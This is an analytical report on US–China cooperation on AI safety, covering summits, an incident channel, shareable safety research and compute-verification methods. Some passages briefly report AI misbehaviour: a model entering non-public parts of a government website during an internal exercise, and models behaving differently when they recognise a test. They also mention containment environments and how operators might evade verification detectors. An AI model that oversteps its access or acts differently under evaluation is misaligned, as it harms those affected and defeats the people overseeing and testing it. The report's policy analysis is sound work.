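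The Singapore Consensus, written after a meeting of more than 100 people in April 2025, sets out research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended the meeting, along with academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

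Having company staff on one side and academics on the other suggests a weakness in the network. Many of the scientists in the AI dialogues don't work for the companies that train the leading models, so, like the Soviet academicians who dealt with NASA in 1964, they are a step removed from the programs that matter. They can identify dangers and propose tests, but they can't decide what a company will disclose.

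Governments have also made contact riskier. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students with links to their country's military research. In May 2025 it said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, though Trump later spoke of welcoming 600,000 students from China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The White House budget office's proposed limits on joint research with China would add to these barriers.

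Espionage cases make contact look more suspicious. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. In November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Neither case involved safety research, but the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended amid similar suspicion.

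China's draft controls do not apply to published papers, so researchers can still exchange finished results by publishing them. That does not help with research too sensitive to publish.

### Two presidents in a cooperative mood

Political timing is more favorable than one would expect from the export controls. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December. Their earlier meetings had produced a promise to communicate better about AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. AI and chips are much more contentious.

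The improvement depends heavily on two people. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party lost control of Congress in November 2026. Apollo-Soyuz had a similar problem, but it flew only three years after the two countries signed the agreement. An AI project that took longer could easily outlast the friendship that made it possible.

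### A gap of months in models and years in chips

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. At the end of 2026 they still appeared to be some months behind. Such estimates compare public models, so they can miss stronger unreleased ones.

The gap in chips is larger. Bessent said Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", though he was defending American policy at the time. China can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a license, but Bessent said there were few orders because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips. China seems to be accepting a worse product for now to avoid depending on a rival (D), as it did in satellite navigation.

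Many of China's leading models are open, which makes the gap in models less important in some respects. According to 荣, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the draft's limit, and ranks among the world's top ten. That rank would have met the draft's test, but DeepSeek has published the whole model, so it is exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the controls could cover it.

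American researchers can already download and test China's open models, so a joint project would teach them little more about those models. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American models, so they would learn more from one. American officials therefore have reason to see the exchange as lopsided.

By the standard used for the historical cases, the gap between the United States and China in AI is small. Tucker's model suggests that a leading country this worried about its position would prefer a much weaker partner. But each country probably has something the other wants. American officials would like Chinese companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them publicly, and China would like more chips. Washington is unlikely to trade chips directly for testing, because testing is a safety measure, while chips would help China make AI more capable.

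### Companies, copies and speed

Private companies own most frontier AI, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could build a joint project without them. In contrast, NASA and the Soviet government owned the spacecraft that docked in 1975. INTELSAT did have a private American partner, Comsat, but Congress had created it for the purpose. Today's AI companies have their own investors, trade secrets and foreign customers.

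Their interests do not always match those of their governments. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 presents the new export controls partly as a response, meant to define in advance which technologies a company may not take abroad.

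AI is also unusually easy to copy. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Christopher Kraft of NASA could argue that nobody would learn to build an Apollo by visiting a factory, but a thief who copies an AI model's parameters gets the finished product. Running it for large numbers of people still takes many chips. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, the lowest level likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders.

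Companies can also learn from a rival's model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on answers from a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. If knowledge leaks anyway, a joint project adds little to R, the rival's gain. But one lapse could give away a whole model, so governments have reason to keep foreigners away from the computers that hold it. The case for keeping them away seems stronger for projects that involve access to a model's parameters, while the case for a joint project is stronger for research on methods that companies would publish sooner or later.

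Chips are much easier to control than software. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United States is currently using this bottleneck to stay ahead, but under a future agreement, states could use it to check how much computing power each side has.

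Diplomats would also have to work much faster than they did on fusion, where 21 years passed between the 1985 Geneva summit and the signing of the ITER agreement. The computing used to train OpenAI's leading models grew about tenfold a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. An American order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, the same number China has now put in its draft. It is encouraging that the two governments could arrive at a common unit. But GPT-4 used about a fifth of that amount, and at tenfold a year a leading model would pass the threshold in less than nine months. Negotiators would need a rule they could update without reopening the whole agreement.

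### OpenAI's proposal for limits

In late 2026, OpenAI began to argue for its own industry-wide limits. On November 23, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers its perplexity to 5.

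A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. It also acknowledges that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

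A limit based on perplexity could miss important abilities. It might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

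Seismologists who monitored nuclear tests had a similar problem, but they could compare their readings with explosions of known size. Nobody has a comparable record linking perplexity to danger. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, just as combining several kinds of seismic wave improved estimates of a bomb's yield.

Any such limit would also have to cover Chinese companies, or American ones would fear being overtaken. Compliance would be easiest to check for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and calculate the score. For closed models, outsiders would need the company's cooperation. An agreement among American competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law, so the companies would probably need their government's approval first.

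### Can safety work be separated from the race?

Optimists accept most of these obstacles but argue that rivals can cooperate on safety while competing in everything else. The Singapore Consensus compares AI developers with competing aircraft manufacturers, which share safety information because an accident hurts the whole industry. Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to pursue cooperative safety efforts alongside its own. Bessent made a similar distinction after the Shenzhen summit when he defended an understanding that humans should make major military decisions. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", while insisting on keeping America's lead.

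The joint Moon landing could not be divided in this way, because each side would have needed to know how the other's rockets worked. Some AI safety work can be divided, because researchers can agree on what to test for, or study how to check a rival's promises, without seeing its best model. Other safety work could help a rival compete if it were shared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful as well as better behaved. Bucknall and colleagues have therefore compared research areas by how risky they would be to share.

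For the United States, S is close to zero, so under the earlier test an AI project has to satisfy B > w × R + D. Suppose w is 4 and D is 1. A project that gives the rival a gain of 0.25 then needs a safety benefit of more than 2, and one that gives it a gain of 2 needs a benefit of more than 9. When w is this high, even a little leakage can outweigh a real improvement in safety.

Politicians also have to believe that the work is separate, as the collapse of the American weapons laboratories' exchange with China showed.

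## What governments have agreed on AI safety

Since 2023, governments have signed several statements on AI safety and set up bodies to study the risks. The agreements that both the United States and China have joined require little of either country, and the more ambitious arrangements lack the support of one or the other.

| Date | Agreement or body | Who takes part | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
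| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None (shared statement) |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks on AI | United States and China | Data exchange |
| November 2024 | Statement on control of nuclear weapons | United States and China | None (parallel pledges) |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | The United States and mostly its allies | Coordinated national programs |
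| August 2025 | UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, appointed over American objections | Common institution |
| August 2025 | UN dialogue on AI governance | Open to all UN members | Data exchange |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | United States and China | Data exchange |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | United States and China | Data exchange, once it works |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military decisions | United States and China, according to Washington | None (verbal understanding) |

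### Two statements and one meeting

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the closing declaration, the signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, but they did not promise to limit or test anything. The declaration falls below all four levels of cooperation because it does not require anyone to exchange data or change a program.

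Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Each side explained its approach to AI risks, a limited form of data exchange. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

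In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed at a summit in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States gave up nothing, since it had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. The pledge is also nearly impossible to verify, because an inspector would have to study the software inside a nuclear command system. Its value is mainly political, because an official who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to contradict his own president's public statement.

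### Institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing AI models around the time of the Bletchley summit. A network of such bodies launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Each member pays for its own work, but they compare methods and sometimes test the same model.

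China is not a member, and at the time it had no single institute that could join. In February 2025, Chinese universities and research organizations presented a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to represent them abroad. The association is much more loosely organized than the British and American institutes.

By then the older institutes were changing their purpose. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same month and had it focus more on crime and national security. In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also assesses rival countries' AI systems and guards American companies against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. It soon published a critical evaluation of models from the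 Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

These changes make it harder to imagine China joining. The American office with the best staff for technical talks is also assigned to look for weaknesses in Chinese models.

### The United Nations track

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. They are not allowed to tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit. The panel is a common institution in form, though its work is closer to data exchange. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled the first two dialogue meetings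 for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. China favors a large role for the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries. It has also proposed a world AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai.

American officials object to anything that looks like international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This makes direct talks the most likely way for Washington and Beijing to reach any agreement.

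### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restored regular contact between the U.S. and Chinese presidents but settled little about AI. The White House said they had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the board was meant for "non-sensitive goods", which excluded AI and advanced chips. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and credited the summit with making the framework for AI talks more pragmatic.

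China and the United States held their first AI dialogue four months later, during an economic and trade negotiation in the United States that September, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American negotiators, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

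Putting AI under the trade negotiators helps because they already meet regularly and can reach both presidents quickly, which the diplomats in Geneva could not easily do. But the arrangement exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. It may also tempt Beijing to ask for chips in return for progress on safety.

Trump did not sound interested in new AI rules when Xi arrived in Washington. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was at least partly wrong about China, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same day that Xi had used the summit to urge safeguards.

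The visit nevertheless ended with an agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
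| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts match closely in substance, partly because both contain very little. Neither commits governments to joint research, common tests or limits on what companies may build.

The difference in names could still cause trouble. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and the Chinese text kept the old term. If an official read "SI incident" literally, the channel would not cover an accident with an ordinary model. The Trump administration probably did not intend this, but using the same term in both texts would help officials who have to decide quickly whether to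 send an alert.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that the United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter as much for AI accidents as the new AI safety channel.

### What each side wanted from the November talks

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted a direct way for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences and said their interests would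 not always coincide.

Beijing did not publish an equivalent list. The best guide to its aims is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing people on the Chinese negotiating side, it named these goals:

- Agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so.
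- Give China a full part in wider discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

According to the article, nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which has to be built from reports. This is a good argument for reporting even minor accidents, much as airlines do.

The two agendas overlap on the incident channel, and China's questions about it are more detailed than anything Bessent said in public. The agendas differ most on the role of other countries, since Kratsios has ruled out the kind of broad international process that China wants. Washington would also be reluctant to accept consequences for failing to report, because it would be promising a rival that it would disclose its own companies' failures.

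### Shenzhen and the missing exchange

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed AI guardrails were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). He told NBC that he meant minimum guardrails and that the two leaders had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These positions are compatible if the guardrails are bilateral and very light. Even that would be a change for Trump, who had not wanted any guardrails two months earlier.

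On November 20, Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this agreement one of the trip's main achievements. But AsiaOne quotes him describing its scope in different ways, at one point as "any military decisions" and at others as only "major military actions" or the launch of a "major military operation".

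A rule about any military decision would affect drones that choose their own targets and defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule about launching major operations would change almost nothing, because neither country is known to let software start a war. The second, narrower reading is more likely. In February 2026, both governments declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Spain, although about 35 other countries supported it.

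China's account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to stay under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better confirmed, because both governments published it. Beijing has not published the Shenzhen understanding, so the evidence for it so far is one American official's description of a conversation.

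As of early December, there was no public sign that the promised November exchange had taken place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but as of November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, Abiri (2026) still described the exchange as due that month and proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the exchange, they may have met privately, or the meeting may have slipped to the presidents' next summit, in Miami in December. Neither government has published any result from it.

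### An incident channel without rules

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Christopher LaRoche made a more careful comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he cited the superpowers' crisis contacts as an example of how rivals can communicate, but argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning and no common idea of how to respond. One side might therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

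The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken hours to arrive. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which both sides preferred because written messages are harder to misunderstand. In June 1967, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the planes on radar might otherwise have feared that the United States was joining the Arab-Israeli war.

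The hotline had no formal threshold at the time. Johnson did not need one because he knew what his aircraft were doing and could judge how it looked from Moscow. In 1971, the superpowers agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This agreement set a threshold and a response, both of which the AI channel lacks.

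The AI channel needs such rules sooner than the hotline did, because a president is unlikely to be the first to know. Several things have to happen before an alert can help:

1. A company notices the incident and works out that its own model caused it.
2. The company tells its government.
3. An official decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. The official sends the alert to someone in the other capital who is on duty and has the authority to act.
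5. The other government checks the alert and decides what to do.

Neither government has publicly explained how any of these steps would work. National rules may not help much either. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but usually gives them 15 days to do so.

A recent accident shows why the threshold is hard to set. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, investigators in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from a leading American company and might have suspected American intelligence. An early warning could have prevented that suspicion, but a threshold based on harm would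 not have required one because the damage was slight. A threshold based on how an incident might look to the other side would work better in such a case.

A very low threshold would produce too many reports. Suppose American companies had 500 minor incidents a year and two that could be mistaken for an attack. If the government reported all 502, the Chinese officials on duty might stop reading them closely. Every report would also reveal something about what American models can do and how well companies control them.

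Who staffs the channel matters because China has sometimes refused American calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Chinese leaders may treat contact as a favor to withhold when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want it. Written alerts between technical staff might avoid some of this problem, since answering one would not imply forgiveness. American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages around the clock so they would know at once if their hotline failed. Nothing public suggests that the United States and China have tested the AI channel.

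The channel should be an easy agreement to keep, judging by the same benefits and drawbacks as the historical cases. It saves no money, but it reveals little information and leaves neither country dependent on the other's systems. The superpowers' missile launch notices lasted, and they had the same advantages. But the joint missile-warning center never opened, even though it also looked harmless.

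### The case for and against the talks

Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a former Pentagon official, made an early case in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 for talks between the United States and China, the leading AI powers. They wanted the two countries' leaders to discuss the dangers of AI directly and to draw on the lessons of nuclear arms control. They warned that AI was moving much faster than nuclear weapons had, so talks had to begin sooner than they had in the nuclear era. They also accepted that arms control methods would need changes, since private companies were leading AI development.

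Analysts quoted by CBS News saw a more modest benefit in the September agreements, which created working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but acknowledged that distrust between the governments could slow even that.

Skeptics can point to the one earlier attempt at official talks, in Geneva, which produced complaints and no second meeting. They suspect that Beijing wants such talks mainly to argue against export controls and learn what worries American officials. Kratsios, another skeptic, accepts dialogue but fears it will lead to international rules. People who worry about losing control of AI have the opposite concern, that leaders can claim progress on safety while the race continues unchanged. This concern is reasonable because Trump has not defined his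 guardrails.

Talks with China are also politically risky for an American president. After Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen, the Senate's Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, called the meeting "a historic embarrassment", according to Reuters. Schumer was criticizing the whole summit, but an AI dialogue that depends on the same friendship could easily draw the same criticism.

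The governments have agreed to very little so far, as the skeptics say. But the skeptics' evidence does not show that an incident channel would be useless, because the governments did not try one in Geneva, and an alert can be valuable even between governments that agree on nothing else. The objection about export controls is stronger, since the AI dialogue now takes place within trade negotiations. If Beijing will answer questions about incidents only in exchange for access to chips, the channel will probably fail, because Washington has shown no willingness to make that trade.

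## Which AI safety research rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Some of this research would be much riskier for governments to share than the rest. Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could most easily cooperate on methods for verifying claims about AI systems and on written protocols. They expected more problems with shared research infrastructure and with evaluations, which test what a model can do.

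### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues looked for four risks in each area of research:

- Joint work may advance frontier AI in general, including abilities that both governments would rather not see.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, may require a detailed description of those networks.
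- It may give a partner a way to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

In the test for joint ventures, research that benefits the rival more or exposes secrets raises R, the rival's relative gain. A backdoor raises D, the harm from depending on a partner. A general advance in AI doesn't change the gap between the rivals, but it lowers B, the safety benefit, if it makes the technology more dangerous for everyone.

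| Research area | Advances frontier AI | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Usually avoidable | Possible, about chips and data centers | Possible, through a hidden backdoor |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable | Little, though a state may bend standards in its own favor |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but partners might notice | Sometimes | Possible, through misuse or tampering |
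| Evaluations | Mostly indirectly | Possible, through testing techniques | Depends on the subject | Possible in joint tests |

Verification is well suited to sharing because it only checks a claim that someone has already made. A better way to confirm how much computing a company used does not make the company's model more capable. Rivals also benefit from developing these methods together, because each side will trust a device more if its own engineers helped design it. American and Soviet teams worked together on such methods when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. The work could still reveal how a country's chips or data centers operate, and a partner could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

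Protocols are even safer to share, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how companies should protect their models from theft, without any company revealing its own defenses. Reviews of published evidence are similarly safe. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) had one leader from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the University of Cambridge, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom.

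Bucknall and colleagues reached these verdicts by reasoning about risk and did not try to compare the benefits. A protocol may be safe to share because it reveals very little. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on two harder subjects, testing for loss of control and building enclosed test environments that a capable model cannot escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now and that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Talks on Lewis's subjects would be easier to start, but exchanges on Sheehan's would do more for safety if they worked.

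### A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose the American and Chinese governments want to know whether new models could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They agree on a test that asks a model a set of questions and scores its answers. If they build and run the test together, they face all four risks.

A test measures a model without improving it, so sharing tests should not directly advance frontier AI. But developers often train their models to do well on difficult tests. A test of weapons knowledge would also let someone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

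The rival could gain more from the techniques that testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers need them because a plain question may not show everything a model can do. When researchers told models to "think step by step", the answers improved on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A government that shares a technique its rival has not discovered may help the rival build better models.

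The questions could expose secrets. If American experts ask repeatedly about one stage of making a weapon, Chinese readers may conclude that Washington considers it the hardest stage, or that American defenses are weak there. Testers who work on the other country's computers could also copy the model or leave themselves a way back in.

The two governments could avoid most of this by agreeing on the rules and testing separately:

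1. They agree on the broad kinds of help that count as dangerous, the number of questions, and the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards.
2. Each government writes its own dangerous questions and keeps them secret.
3. Each also writes harmless questions about ordinary laboratory biology, following the same rules. Both governments put both harmless sets to the same open-weight model and compare the scores.
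4. Each tests its own companies' models on its own premises.
5. They tell each other which models they tested and whether each one passed.

| What a partner learns | One joint test | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of dangerous help | In detail | In broad terms |
| Dangerous questions and answers | All of them | None |
| Testing techniques | All of them | Only those in the agreed rules |
| Access to the model | Yes | No |
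| Result | Full score | Pass or fail |

The harmless questions serve as a reference for this test, as explosions of known size did for seismologists. But small differences in the scores would mean little. If each set has 200 questions and a model gets about half of them right, chance alone can separate its scores on two equally hard sets by about 10 percentage points. With 800 questions in each set, the gap falls to about 5 points. Even a close match would not prove that the secret questions were as hard as the harmless ones.

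Separate testing also requires each government to believe the other's results. Washington could check China's results for its open-weight models itself, but Beijing could not check American results for closed models. An honest government could also report wrong results, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test. This is one of the problems Sheehan wanted the two countries to study.

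Even so, a government would benefit from the test without trusting its partner. Terrorists could use an American model against Americans, so Washington has its own reasons to test honestly. The American and British institutes have gone further and tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release, but their countries are close allies. Bessent has already put pre-release testing on the agenda for talks with China, so the two governments could at least discuss a test of this kind.

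### How countries might verify an AI agreement

A treaty that limited AI training would need much stronger evidence of compliance than a promise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm both that companies are using their declared computing as they say and that nobody is hiding more of it. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so these checks would not cover smaller users.

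Inspectors could begin by comparing how much computing a data center could have done with how much its records show. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, and normally gets 40 percent of that. In 90 days it can do about 3.1 × 10^25 calculations. If the company's records account for only 2 × 10^25, inspectors would want to know whether the chips stood idle or did undeclared work. They could measure the electricity the chips used and rerun parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust.

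Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle catch violations without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | The chip keeps a record of its work | A rival may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
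| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals | Needs trusted computers to analyze the data |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how loyal the insiders are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and satellites | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

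Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews fairly soon. The technical layers still need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until that research is done.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries data in or out of a data center. The taps would record a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor could later pick codes at random and demand the matching data, which a secure facility would examine without showing it to the auditor's government. If a company falsified 1 percent of its records and the auditor checked 300, the chance of missing every false one would be about 5 percent (0.99^300). The design relies on simple optical parts so that neither country has to trust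 the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program learned from these recordings what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among permitted tasks, usually within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours.

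However, the method depends on inspectors recording a baseline that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program may classify training as normal and fail to flag it later. Kimpson also used one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. A frontier data center has many thousands of chips, and its owner has much more to gain from evading detection.

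Other methods are further from use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would most need were the least developed. Chips that count their own calculations might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, so a treaty could not rely on them for five and a half to eight years. Governments could require such features while so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. He also thinks the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use, because no device can keep out a determined state forever.

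Inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology by visiting data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is hopeful about ambitious agreements for this reason. But inspectors who walk through a data center may learn how its owner protects it, which would increase the risk of leaks. Rivals that fear espionage will probably find inspections harder to accept than sealed sensors.

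Verification could also benefit both countries. Baker and colleagues point out that if the United States could confirm what Chinese companies were doing with American chips, it might allow sales under certain conditions instead of banning them. They also warn that even perfect verification would show only that everyone had followed the rule. A limit on computing could be easy to check and still fail to cover the most dangerous models.

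### Proposals for a joint institution

Some researchers want countries to build frontier AI together, or at least to share the computers for it. They often call this a "CERN for AI", but the phrase covers very different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage lists some of the open choices, including whether the project would replace private AI development or run alongside it. He also doubts whether the term is worth keeping.

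| | European "CERN for AI" | INTELSAT for AI | Allied public-private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trustworthy AI and European independence | A temporary monopoly on building human-level AI | A safer and more legitimate route to advanced AI |
| Members | The EU, individual countries and companies | Nine founding allies, then others | The United States, its allies and AI companies |
| Control | A body under EU law | Votes by share, with 52 percent for Washington | Mainly the US government |
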